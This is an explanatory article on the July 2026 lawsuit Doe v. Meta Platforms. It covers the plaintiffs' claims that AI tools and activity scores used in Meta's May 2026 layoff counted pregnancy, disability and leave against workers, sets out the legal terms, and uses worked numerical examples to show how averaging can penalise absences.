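# The July 2026 lawsuit over AI and leave-takers in Meta's layoffs

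## Meta's 2026 layoff and the legal terms of the dispute

*Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* is a lawsuit over how Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, chose whom to cut in a mass layoff in May 2026. Twenty-six employees selected for the layoff filed the suit anonymously on 13 July 2026, in the federal district court for Northern California. They allege that Meta used AI tools and records of workers' computer activity to score and rank staff for its termination list, and that the scores counted pregnancy, disability and medical or family leave against them. Meta denies this, and a spokesperson said that people, not AI, made the decisions (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*). Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the layoff. At a hearing on 24 August, he indicated that the workers would probably not get the longer-lasting order they also wanted and that their claims probably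 belonged in private arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). The workers had already opened arbitration cases by late July.

The plaintiffs' central allegation, that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off, remains untested, as does their description of Meta's tools. Meta's reply rests partly on a sworn statement by Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department, that "human business leaders" made the choices using documented, neutral criteria. Orrick has considered only whether to freeze the layoff during the arbitrations. He has doubted the plaintiffs' evidence but made no final finding on whether Meta used AI this way.

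### The layoff, from April to July

On 17 April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta would cut a tenth of its staff in late May and make further cuts in the second half of the year. Meta declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026). Six days later Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, confirmed the May layoff in a memo to employees. She told them she would normally have settled more of the details first but was writing because the news had leaked, according to the extracts in AdNews' *Meta cuts 10% of staff* (2026).

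Gale put the cut at about 10 percent of the workforce and set it for 20 May. Meta had 78,865 employees at its last count, and 10 percent of that is just under 7,900 people, which most reports round to 8,000. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reported that the company also dropped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies. Employment lawyers call this kind of cut a reduction in force, meaning a layoff that removes many jobs at once for business reasons rather than individual misconduct.

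Gale wrote in the memo that Meta was making the cuts to run the company more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other ..." She did not name AI in that sentence, but Fortune (2026) took it as an allusion to AI spending, and the company's budget supports that reading. ABC7 News' *Meta sends out layoff notices to 8,000 employees* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 capital spending at $72.2 billion. Meta forecast between $125 billion and $145 billion for 2026, roughly 1.7 to 2 times as much, with much of it for AI.

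Many accounts add that Meta was trying to become an "AI-first" company. *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, puts the phrase in quotation marks and presents it as part of Meta's April announcement. *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, uses it as the reporters' own description. The phrase does not appear in the sentence where Gale gave her reasons, which were financial. A need to pay for data centres could explain why Meta cut 8,000 jobs, but not why it chose one employee over another, which is what the lawsuit is about.

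On 18 May, two days before the notices went out, employees learned that Meta would move another 7,000 people to AI work. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that Reuters had seen an internal memo assigning them to four new teams. Earlier that month, Meta had begun moving staff into one new AI group, Applied AI and Engineering, which had about 2,000 members. Meta told managers that joining was not optional, and it said that those who joined would be safe from the layoff.

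The layoff emails began going out at 4 a.m. on 20 May in Singapore and reached staff in Meta's other time zones as morning came there. Gale had told staff to stay at home that day. In the email, which NewsX (2026) printed, Meta told recipients that it had eliminated their roles and was starting a "non-working notice period." Meta deactivated their badges, cut off their access to internal systems that morning and released them from further work. It kept paying their full salary and benefits, and their stock grants continued to vest, until each person's "Termination Date."

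The email also said that any leave of absence would end on the termination date, even if the employee had leave remaining, although disability benefits could continue for those who qualified. Severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, minus the notice period, and employees had to sign a separation agreement to receive it. Meta also offered to pay 18 months of health insurance premiums. Employees who found and accepted another job at Meta at least a week before the termination date would stay with the company.

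Meta filed layoff notices with state authorities on 22 May. LayoffTracker, a website that collects such filings, lists 22 July as the effective date for 3,270 employees in six Californian cities, including 2,212 in Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters. The date is the same for 1,395 employees in King County, Washington. Together, these layoffs make up well over half of the worldwide total. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, meanwhile told staff that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to VCPost (2026). This conflicted with the April report of further cuts later in the year.

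### Why the plaintiffs were still on the payroll

The plaintiffs sued nine days before the first separations. Ortutay and Olson (2026) reported in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* that all 26 were still Meta employees at that point. They had lost their system access on 20 May and had done no work since, but Meta was still paying them. Meta described its laid-off staff the same way in its court filings, according to Wiessner of Reuters. Many were to leave on 22 July, and others later in July or in August. Large American layoffs normally have a gap between notice and departure because federal law generally requires 60 days' warning.

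Many reports nonetheless called them former employees. *Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems* (Campbell, 2026) did so the day after the filing. A note by the law firm Carlton Fields, *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, opens with "26 former Meta employees" but uses "current and former" a few paragraphs later. The mistake is easy to make because an employee with no badge, system access or duties looks much like a former one.

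The workers asked Orrick to keep their jobs, salaries and health plans from ending, rather than to reinstate them. Their lawyers said the suit sought only to preserve the status quo until the arbitrations were over. Once 22 July had passed, the request began to change. A Reuters analysis of that date, which Euronext carried, described the order still under consideration as one that would put the workers back in their jobs. By the August hearing, at least those whose termination dates had passed could fairly be called "former" employees.

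### Meta's earlier cuts

The May layoff was Meta's largest since 2022 and 2023, when it cut more than 21,000 jobs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta cuts 10% of staff, cancels 6,000 open roles* (2026). The rounds in between were much smaller. Meta cut 600 jobs in late 2025 and more than 1,000 in early 2026 as it retreated from virtual reality. FOX Business' *Meta slashes roughly 700 jobs; layoffs hit multiple teams across the company* reported that in March 2026 it cut roughly 700 across Reality Labs (its hardware division), Facebook, recruiting and sales.

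Meta also cut staff in 2025, but it labelled those people low performers. Nicolas Franchet, a former senior director, has sued over that label and alleges age discrimination. He says that Meta had rated him "At or Above Expectations" six months before it dismissed him, LatestLY reported. An employee in his position has a rating to dispute, whereas in the standard text of its May 2026 email, Meta told people that it had eliminated their roles and did not explain why it had kept a colleague in a similar role.

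### The legal terms

Protected leave is one of two things the plaintiffs say Meta held against them. It is time off for illness, birth, bonding or family care that the law forbids an employer to hold against a worker. If a father takes eight weeks off after a birth, his employer must not move him up a layoff list because of those weeks. An employer may still lay off someone who is on leave, provided that the leave played no part in the choice. About half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving, by Ortutay and Olson's count: eight women who took pregnancy or maternity leave, four men who took parental leave, and one woman who cared for a relative and then took bereavement leave.

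A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job or its conditions that lets a disabled or pregnant worker do the job, such as dictation software for a programmer with an injured wrist. Published accounts differ on how many of the 26 plaintiffs had sought one. Ortutay and Olson report that every plaintiff had both taken protected leave and requested or received an accommodation. Carlton Fields lists these as alternatives. In its account, each plaintiff had, in the 24 months before the layoff, taken, requested or won approval for leave, met interference when trying to take it, or requested or received an accommodation. The second account fits more easily with a group that includes several new parents, since not all of them would have needed an accommodation.

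The next two terms describe different ways an employer can discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a director puts an engineer on the layoff list because she is pregnant. The dispute is then about the director's reason. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral but is not justified by business need. Suppose a company lays off whoever wrote the least code in the past six months, and women returning from maternity leave lose their jobs at twice the rate of everyone else. Even if nobody intended that result, the company would have to defend the rule itself by showing that the job required it.

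If people made every decision for lawful reasons, Meta has a strong defense against a claim of disparate treatment. That defense is weaker against a claim of disparate impact, because a manager acting in good faith could still have relied on a score that fell whenever someone took leave. The parties dispute whether Meta's managers relied on any such score.

Arbitration is a private hearing that the parties agree by contract to use in place of court. A paid arbitrator, often a lawyer or retired judge, decides the case without a jury. Meta's employees signed arbitration agreements as a condition of their jobs, Black reported, and the plaintiffs have taken their claims to the American Arbitration Association, which administers such hearings. Each plaintiff must bring a case individually. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than litigation, Wiessner noted, while critics say it often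 favours employers and discourages workers from complaining.

The agreements contain a narrow exception that lets either side ask a court for temporary relief. Employers use such clauses more often than employees do, for instance to stop a departing employee from taking trade secrets to a rival, but in this case the plaintiffs invoked the exception. They asked Orrick for two kinds of order that would preserve the status quo while arbitrators decided whether Meta had discriminated against them.

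A temporary restraining order is a short emergency court order that freezes matters until a fuller hearing. For example, a judge might use one on a Friday to stop a demolition crew until both sides can argue about the house the following week. A preliminary injunction lasts longer, holding matters in place until the court decides the claims. In the same dispute, it would keep the house standing until the court decided who owned it. To get either order, a plaintiff must show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or later relief could not repair. Losing the house would probably qualify, but missing a month's rent would not, because the other side could pay it back.

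The restraining order would have stopped the separations due to begin on 22 July. The plaintiffs also wanted it to bar Meta from reducing their pay or benefits and require the company to preserve its data, according to Manatt. The preliminary injunction would have lasted until the individual arbitrations ended. Neither order would have settled who was right about the selection. An arbitrator could still rule for or against a worker, whether or not Orrick had temporarily protected that worker's job.

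## What Meta measured about its staff before the layoff

The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of internal AI systems to "score, rank, and select" people for the layoff, according to extracts from the complaint in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The five they name are Metamate, Meta's internal assistant, which runs on a large language model; second-brain agents, which the plaintiffs say learn from an employee's own messages and documents; activity data from company devices; dashboards of AI token usage; and AI-assisted performance reviews. Journalists had written about all five before the suit, so there is little doubt that they existed in some form, but the two sides dispute what Meta did with them.

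Coverage of the case often conflates three claims: that Meta collected data about its employees' work, that it used the data to score each person, and that the scores reached whoever chose the layoffs. Meta could have recorded keystrokes to train a model without calculating anything about the person typing. It could also have ranked people on a dashboard that nobody consulted when choosing whom to lay off. In the table below, a point is "documented" if Meta has confirmed it or journalists learned it from employees or internal material, and "alleged" if it rests on the complaint.

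| System | Meta collected the data | Meta scored individuals with it | The score reached those choosing the layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamate | Documented | Alleged | Alleged |
| Second-brain agents | Documented | Alleged | Alleged |
| Activity data | Documented | Alleged; Meta denies it | Alleged; Meta denies it |
| Token dashboards | Documented | Documented | Alleged; Meta denies it |
| Performance reviews | Documented | Documented, but the role of AI use is in dispute | Meta says past ratings counted; the plaintiffs allege that AI use did too |

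### Metamate and second-brain agents

By late 2025 some Meta employees were using Metamate to write performance reviews. People Matters, citing Business Insider, reported that the tool was optional and adoption was uneven, with some employees using it extensively and others wanting only a first template. One said it worked poorly without enough detail about a project, so its drafts needed editing by hand. Meta also offered an "AI Performance Assistant" for writing reviews, which combined Metamate with Google's Gemini model, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*.

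In that role Metamate could change the wording of a review, which is different from ranking people for a layoff. Finet's *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, one of the fuller accounts of the complaint, lists Metamate among the alleged selection tools but doesn't explain what part it played. A director could in principle have asked it to compare two engineers, and Meta would hold any record of such a conversation.

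It is less clear what the second-brain agents were, because the plaintiffs and the earlier press reports describe rather different things. According to Newswav's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg developing AI agent to manage company*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, a Meta employee built a tool called Second Brain on Anthropic's Claude model. eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* reported that staff used it to index and search project documents, and that it was introduced to them as "meant to be like an AI chief of staff." Employees also had My Claw, an agent that could read their chat logs and work files and contact colleagues for them.

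The plaintiffs, by contrast, describe agents trained on individual employees' files and communications (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is being sued over claims its AI systems targeted disabled workers*). Finet adds that the agents use this material to replicate the employee's output. The difference could matter because a search tool mainly helps the person who uses it, whereas a working imitation of an employee might persuade a manager that the company could do without that employee. But the press reports do not show Meta using either Second Brain or My Claw to score anyone.

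### Keystrokes, clicks and screenshots

Meta's tracking software has the best-documented history of the five systems. On 21 April 2026, two days before Gale confirmed the layoff, a research scientist announced it in an internal channel for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that builds the company's AI models. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) calls it the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screen snapshots. It covered only US employees.

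The scientist wrote that Meta's models struggled with basic computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work." A day earlier, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told staff that the company would collect more internal data. He wanted AI agents to "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them.

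Meta has consistently said that it would not judge people by this data. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told Reuters in April that Meta would use it only for model training and not for performance assessments. The company also told Fortune that it would not use the data for any other purpose (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). In a recording of a company meeting that leaked in May, Zuckerberg said that none of the data had gone into "surveillance, or performance tracking" (Blizine, 2026). These statements predate the lawsuit, so Meta did not devise them as a defense to it, but an outsider could not test them without Meta's records.

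The plaintiffs' account partly agrees with Meta's. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026), they allege that the company used the monitoring data to build AI tools, including in the engineering group to which it moved staff without giving them a choice. They also allege, contrary to Meta's April statements, that it used the data for a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, browser history, messages and email. The reports on MCI from April to June do not describe such a score.

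The timing also makes it less likely that the alleged score came from MCI. Meta announced MCI 29 days before it sent the layoff notices, so any score would have used a few weeks of recordings at most. A plaintiff who came back from leave in 2025 would have had as many weeks of recordings as a colleague who had never been away. And MCI could not have supplied scores for staff abroad, though the layoff was worldwide. These objections are much weaker if the alleged score drew on older device logs. Finet's summary mentions data "continuously captured from Meta-issued devices" and does not name MCI as the source.

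### What the staff objected to

Employees began questioning the programme within days. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Bosworth's replies on internal forums. When one employee asked about opting out, he wrote that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop." He confirmed that the software could observe Gmail and suggested that anyone concerned avoid checking personal email at work. He also said the programme had completed a privacy review.

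*Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models* disputed how openly Meta had acted. It said that Meta had announced MCI in a "limited audience group," that nobody had shown staff a completed privacy review when they asked for one, and that executives could opt out. Its account of the announcement supports one detail of the later complaint, in which the plaintiffs say that an engineer rather than a senior leader announced the monitoring, in a post that few people would have seen. The plaintiffs also say that at least some teams got no consent prompt.

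On 12 May, eight days before the layoff notices, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet-paper dispensers at several American offices. The flyers read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and directed people to a petition, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Employees Protest Mouse-Tracking Software Amid Growing Unrest* (2026). More than 1,600 employees signed an internal petition that month.

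Reports suggested that Meta was collecting more data than it had first described. *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the monitoring extended to Gmail, Google's chat service, Metamate and the coding program that most engineers use. The plaintiffs say it also included location data. *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns* (Apostol) refers to reports in May that MCI was collecting more data than Meta had said and storing it unencrypted.

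In June Meta partly relented and let employees switch the tracking off for 30 minutes at a time. On 22 June an engineer reported in a security notice that anyone inside the company could open the collected data. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the exposed data spanned 45,000 database tables and included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data." Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

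The phrase "people and performance data" is the closest the public reporting comes to linking the tracking with the evaluation of staff, but it does not establish a link. Software that takes pictures of screens could have captured performance reviews by accident when managers had them open. Meta could also have deliberately stored evaluation records with the tracking data. The exposure does mean that managers could, for some period, have looked at the recordings. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that Meta had no indication of employees improperly accessing any data.

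Meta suspended MCI the same day. It would not say for how long, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). WIRED still described the programme as paused in September. Meta had sent the layoff notices a month before the suspension.

### Dashboards of AI token usage

AI token usage is the amount of text that a worker's AI tools process. A token is about four characters of English by OpenAI's estimate, and a prompt of one or two sentences is roughly 30 tokens. Someone at Meta certainly ranked named individuals by token count, but it is unclear whether anyone did so with the keystroke data.

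An employee first tracked staff AI use as a game. The company-wide leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model, listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend," according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be*. Total usage over 30 days passed 60 trillion tokens. The top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at the list price of one Claude model. Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The creator took the leaderboard down in April, two days after The Information reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal.

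That leaderboard was unofficial and disappeared about six weeks before the layoff notices, so it is poor evidence of how Meta chose whom to lay off. Munis also mentions a more relevant source, a separate official dashboard of token usage aimed at software engineers. eWeek reported that Meta had dashboards tracking adoption of AI tools across teams. Team totals don't show which employees were slow to adopt the tools, but the plaintiffs say that Meta's dashboards also sorted individual employees by stage of adoption, with labels such as "AI Native," "AI First" and "AI Enabled."

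Meta has not denied that the labels existed. Clayton told WIRED in September that Meta never used labels such as "AI Native" for performance evaluation. So it is reasonably well established that Meta counted token usage and that people at the company could see how individuals compared. But no public document or witness has shown that the people who drew up the layoff list saw those figures.

### AI use in performance reviews

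But Meta did tell its staff that AI would matter to their evaluations. In 2025 Gale told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, Munis reported, citing Business Insider. In January 2026 the company introduced Checkpoint, a review programme that sorts employees into four groups and rewards the highest performers, according to *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026). Bonuses for the best ratings could reach 200 percent.

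heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes what the software behind Checkpoint was supposed to measure. It could count the lines of code that a developer had written with AI, along with some 200 other data points, such as errors in the code and the amount written without AI. Most of the data came from sources that Meta already collected, including Google Workspace. A Meta human resources manager said that Checkpoint was a way of capturing effectiveness and not a dedicated activity tracker. That fits the company's later position, but a count of AI-written lines is still a measure of how someone uses AI.

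According to Finet, the plaintiffs say that AI adoption was Checkpoint's primary metric, that AI-assisted tools had largely replaced manager-led reviews, and that many employees' Checkpoint scores dropped sharply after a vacation or protected leave. If those scores existed before 20 May, they would be the closest match to the mechanism the plaintiffs describe.

The dates make this uncertain. Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026) quotes an internal memo saying that Meta planned to begin the new review system in "mid-year 2026." On that schedule, the first full set of Checkpoint ratings would probably have come too late for a list ready by 20 May. The employees may have been looking at running scores from the software, which could have been available earlier. Meta's records should show what managers could see in April and May.

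After the plaintiffs sued, Meta denied basing performance reviews or terminations on AI usage, Wiessner reported. Its denial about reviews is hard to reconcile with what it had told employees. In Meta's defense, Gale's phrase "AI-driven impact" could mean the results a person gets with AI, not how much they use it. But Meta's internal guidance seems to have been worded less carefully. WIRED reported in September, citing three employees who had received the announcement, that new review guidance replaced references to judging people on "usage of AI" and their "AI Native" designation. The new wording allows for results achieved through "AI or other means."

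Clayton said the change only emphasized that Meta had always evaluated people on their contributions. But Meta would have had little reason to remove those criteria if they had never been in the guidance. That same week Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact," according to reporting by The Information that WIRED cites. Meta was making a promise about future evaluations, not admitting that it had used those measures before. Still, the September reporting makes the denial about reviews look doubtful, though it doesn't bear directly on the denial about terminations.

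The two denials are still connected, because *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Doan's sworn list of selection criteria includes "historical performance ratings." If AI use had lowered someone's rating, it could have counted against them in the layoff without any manager opening a token dashboard. Much depends on which ratings Meta used. Ratings for 2025 would mostly reflect work done before "AI-driven impact" became a core expectation, so they would give the plaintiffs a weaker link than any rating or interim score from 2026.

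## How activity scores can count leave against a worker

The plaintiffs argue that Meta measured employees' activity and treated the lack of it during leave as poor work. *AI on the Layoff List* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Butzel, notes that the complaint does not claim Meta fed medical records into a program that then picked out sick or pregnant employees.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta's tools kept scoring employees during their leave. Employees who were away wrote no code, sent no messages and used no AI, so their scores were low. The plaintiffs say Meta then ranked its staff on those scores and chose people for the layoff from the bottom of the ranking. The complaint says that the inputs to the scores "cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave. As quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Layoff Decisions For AI, By AI, and Because of AI* (2026), it lists those inputs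 as performance ratings, calibration scores, productivity and output metrics, "AI-native" ratings and AI token usage. In calibration, managers compare ratings across teams to hold them to a common standard.

HR Grapevine's *'Penalized'* (2026) quotes a more detailed version of the claim, that an employee who takes twelve weeks off cannot build up code commits (saved changes to a program) or token usage "at the rate of a continuously present peer." The plaintiffs add that Meta did not exclude leave from any measure of output or flag leave-takers' cases for human review.

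A running total stops growing when a person stops working, but no one has proven that Meta ranked people on such totals. The Miami Herald's *Former employees accuse Meta of using AI to target workers on leave* points out that the complaint names the inputs but gives no formula or weights. It is also unclear whether Meta adjusted its figures for time away. Some summaries present allegations as fact. Hinckley Allen's *Meta's AI Layoff Lawsuit* (2026), for example, states that Meta did not pause its monitoring during leave, but so far only the plaintiffs have said so.

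If a system stores a blank for a week of leave, an average of the employee's weekly activity skips that week, but if it stores a zero, the average treats the week as one in which the employee came to work and did nothing. The plaintiffs say Meta's system did something like storing a zero, and that "the absence of that data is recorded by the system as reduced performance." One of them says her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system counted her time away as a gap, according to Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*. She could have seen the score fall, but she would probably need Meta's records to prove the cause.

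### Two equal engineers

Suppose an employer scores two equally good engineers, Tom and Ruth, over 26 weeks, and each earns 100 points in a normal week. This is an illustration, not Meta's formula. Tom works all 26 weeks and earns 2,600 points, while Ruth is on leave for 16, works the other 10 and earns 1,000.

If the employer divides both totals by 26, Tom averages 100 and Ruth averages 38. If it divides each total by the number of weeks that person worked, both average 100.

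Now suppose that Ruth worked six weeks before her leave and four after it. The last four were slow, at 60 points each, because colleagues had taken over her projects and she had to catch up. Her total is 840 points, or 84 for each week worked.

| Calculation | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 26 weeks | 100 | 38 |
| Average over weeks worked | 100 | 100 |
| Average over weeks worked, with four slow weeks after the leave | 100 | 84 |

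Even a score of 84, which may not look alarming, can lead to a layoff when a company ranks its workers. Suppose the other engineers on Ruth's team of 20 score between 85 and 115, and the company cuts the lowest two. Ruth would be one of them. A manager looking at the list would see that she ranked last, but not that a month of catching up had put her there.

When an employer averages over calendar weeks, longer absences lower the score more. A week's holiday would take Ruth's score from 100 to 96, and eight weeks of parental leave would take it to 69. If Checkpoint scores did fall after vacations as well as after protected leave, as the plaintiffs say, the software probably ignored the reason for an absence. Most people take some holiday, so the effect of holidays would largely even out across a team, but the effect of a four-month leave would not. Ortutay and Olson reported that the plaintiffs'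 lawyers argue such scoring hurts women more, since they take more of the leave for pregnancy and caregiving.

### Which absences a score could catch

The period a score covers matters as much as the averaging. A 26-week score ending with the notices of 20 May 2026 would start on 19 November 2025, so it would include no missing weeks for an employee who had returned from leave in summer 2025. But the plaintiffs' absences could date from up to 24 months before the layoff. The oldest could have counted only if Meta used a much longer period, or an older rating that the leave had already lowered.

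Very recent leave raises the opposite difficulty. Boran's *When does human approval become merely decorative?* reports that one plaintiff is a manager whom Meta laid off 16 days into a medical leave. Sixteen missing days would lower a score of 100 only to 91 in a 26-week average, but to 47 in a 30-day average. Meta's unofficial token leaderboard used 30-day totals. If Meta settled its list some time before it sent the notices, fewer of his days away could have counted.

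Much of the coverage features a scientist who was on approved pre-birth leave when Meta told her, two days before she gave birth, that it had eliminated her role. She too had probably not been away long enough to lower a half-year average by much. Her case and the manager's may show some other kind of discrimination, but they are weak evidence that a long-run activity score put them on the layoff list.

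### Lower scores in the weeks worked

Dividing by weeks worked gives Ruth and Tom equal scores only if a normal week earns the same score throughout the period. That is doubtful for AI token usage, because Meta's new emphasis on AI in evaluations gave employees a reason to use the tools more as 2026 went on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said on a podcast that within a year or two a strong engineer's token spending might equal their salary, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Sued for Allegedly Using AI to Lay Off Employees on Leave*. His forecast suggests that Meta's managers expected steep growth.

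Suppose that a typical engineer's AI use grows steadily from 50 points a week to 150 over the 26 weeks. Tom keeps pace and averages 100. Ruth keeps pace for the first ten weeks and then goes on leave for the remaining 16. She matched Tom in every week they both worked, but her average per week worked is 68 because everybody used less AI in those early weeks.

If she instead takes the first 16 weeks off and matches Tom from the day she returns, she averages 132 and looks better than he does. So rising use mainly hurts people who are away towards the end of the period. Someone who returns earlier may still lose out, because her first weeks back will be slow while she learns tools that her colleagues have had months to learn.

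A disability can lower a score even if the worker takes no leave. An engineer whose accommodation is a four-day week might score 80 points a week for all 26 weeks. Dividing by hours instead of weeks would give her the same score as Tom. But if she instead worked full weeks and her condition slowed her down, dividing by hours would not raise her score. Activity data can also mislead when a programmer dictates code because of an injured wrist, since he will press few keys even if he produces as much as anyone on the team.

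Finally, a human reviewer may see a thin record and conclude that the employee did little. Two of the plaintiffs' allegations are close to this. HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that one manager linked an employee's lowered rating to the "broken time" when an injury kept him from working. Another employee's performance review said that his demotion "followed his return from medical leave." "Followed" could describe the order of events and not their cause. Still, an arbitrator can read a written review, which makes it stronger evidence than a guess about how a dashboard worked.

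These two allegations also complicate the plaintiffs' case. They suggest that managers at Meta counted absence against people, while the plaintiffs' main claim is that software replaced managers' judgments. Both could be true if a manager lowered a rating because of an absence and a ranking tool later used that rating.

### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

Law firms writing about the case have mostly advised employers to keep protected leave from affecting activity scores. Hinckley Allen recommends pausing any scoring system during a protected absence. Holland & Hart advises employers to check that people who took leave had an equal opportunity to build up whatever the employer measures. Employers could do this in several ways, but none fully solves the problem.

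Dividing by time worked is the simplest correction. It raises Ruth's score from 38 to 100 in the basic example. It doesn't correct for her slow return, which leaves her at 84, or for the growth in AI use, which leaves her at 68. Dividing by hours helps a person on a reduced schedule but not one whose disability slows their work. An employer also can't sensibly divide a label such as "AI Native" by the number of weeks someone was present.

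When the score is a plain average, leaving out the leave period gives the same result as dividing by weeks worked. An employer can leave out the first four weeks after the return as well, which brings Ruth's score back to 100. It can also drop the weeks of Ruth's leave from Tom's record, so that it compares the two only over weeks when both were at work. In the example with rising AI use, both then score 68.

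The drawback is that Ruth's score now rests on much less evidence. One bad week is a tenth of her ten-week record but only a twenty-sixth of Tom's, so luck will move her average further in both directions, and only the downward swings matter in a layoff. Suppose that all the engineers are equally good, that their weekly scores vary by chance along a bell curve, and that the company cuts anyone whose average falls below the cutoff for the lowest tenth of engineers with 26 weeks of data. Tom's risk is 10 percent. Ruth's is about 21 percent with ten weeks of data, and about 27 percent if the employer also leaves out her four weeks of catching up. Real engineers differ in ability, which would narrow the gap, but a short record would still be a disadvantage near the cutoff.

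If Ruth had a good rating before she left, the employer can carry it forward, so that neither her leave nor her slow return lowers it. Meta may have done something similar for some of the plaintiffs, since it says past ratings were among the criteria its managers used. A 2025 rating could not have counted a leave taken in 2026 against anyone.

But if a manager marked someone down for "broken time," carrying the old rating forward preserves that penalty. People made similar complaints about Meta before the 2026 layoff. Berger (2025), in *Laid-off Meta employees blast Zuckerberg*, reported that some of the people Meta cut as low performers that February said the decision blindsided them after parental leave. A rating from before AI use became a core expectation is also weak evidence of how someone would have done under the new standard, and a recent hire may have no earlier rating.

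The plaintiffs say the law required individual review and that Meta skipped it. Of these remedies, only individual review can deal properly with a disability that lowers output, because a person can ask what the employee achieved under the conditions they worked in. A reviewer can also recognise when a month was slow because the employee had just returned from leave. But human reviewers can hold leave against a worker too, as the manager's alleged comment about "broken time" suggests. Holland & Hart warns that a manager who merely approves a ranking built on flawed inputs adds little. The reviewer needs to know how the ranking was made and whether it allowed for absences, and must have real authority to override it.

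A reviewer also has to know about a leave to correct for it. Meta told the court that its criteria did not include leave status or history, disability status or accommodation requests, according to Hinckley Allen. If managers followed those criteria, they did not knowingly mark people down for leave. But if a leave had already lowered any figure they saw, the criteria gave them no reason to look for the cause and correct the figure.

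The plaintiffs have asked for an independent audit that would try to make the correction afterwards. The auditor would "recompute selection scores using leave- and accommodation-neutralized inputs," in the wording Finet quotes. If removing the leave moved an employee above the cutoff, that would be strong evidence that they lost their job because of it. An auditor could remove leave fairly mechanically because it has start and end dates, but a disability usually has no such dates, so the auditor would have to estimate what the person would have produced without it. The recalculation would also only work if Meta had selection scores. If managers chose people without them, as Meta maintains, an auditor would have to examine the managers' reasons instead.

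## The legal claims filed on 13 July 2026

The 71-page complaint makes 21 claims on behalf of 26 plaintiffs, identified as Doe 1 to Doe 26. They worked for Meta as engineers, managers, researchers and designers, according to Hinckley Allen. They live in California, Washington, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Florida and the District of Columbia. Thirteen of them, including four fathers, had taken leave for pregnancy, for a new child or to care for a relative. Accounts of the others mention medical leave, injuries and requests for accommodation.

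One man alleges that his manager warned him that taking leave would put him on the layoff list. According to Ortutay and Olson's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026), he had disclosed a "serious health condition and disability" and had approval from Meta's own provider, but he says Meta offered him no accommodation. HRD describes a plaintiff, perhaps the same man, whose manager allegedly told him that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to termination. The manager then allegedly proposed a "win-win" in which the employee would drop the leave and get a favourable performance letter, but refused to put any of this in writing, to "avoid a paper trail." Without a written record, the claim may depend on whether an arbitrator believes the employee or the manager.

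### Whether the suit is a class action

The plaintiffs appear to be suing only for themselves. HRD reported that they seek no class-wide relief because Meta's employment agreements require individual arbitration, and HR Grapevine reported that the agreements include a class action waiver. *Meta sued over alleged AI-driven layoffs targeting protected workers* (Daily Journal, 2026) therefore appears to be wrong in calling the case a "proposed class action," in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The audit the plaintiffs want would also cover only them. In the wording Finet quotes, it would identify "any named Plaintiff" whose selection Meta could not justify on neutral grounds, so the thousands of other people in the layoff would gain nothing directly.

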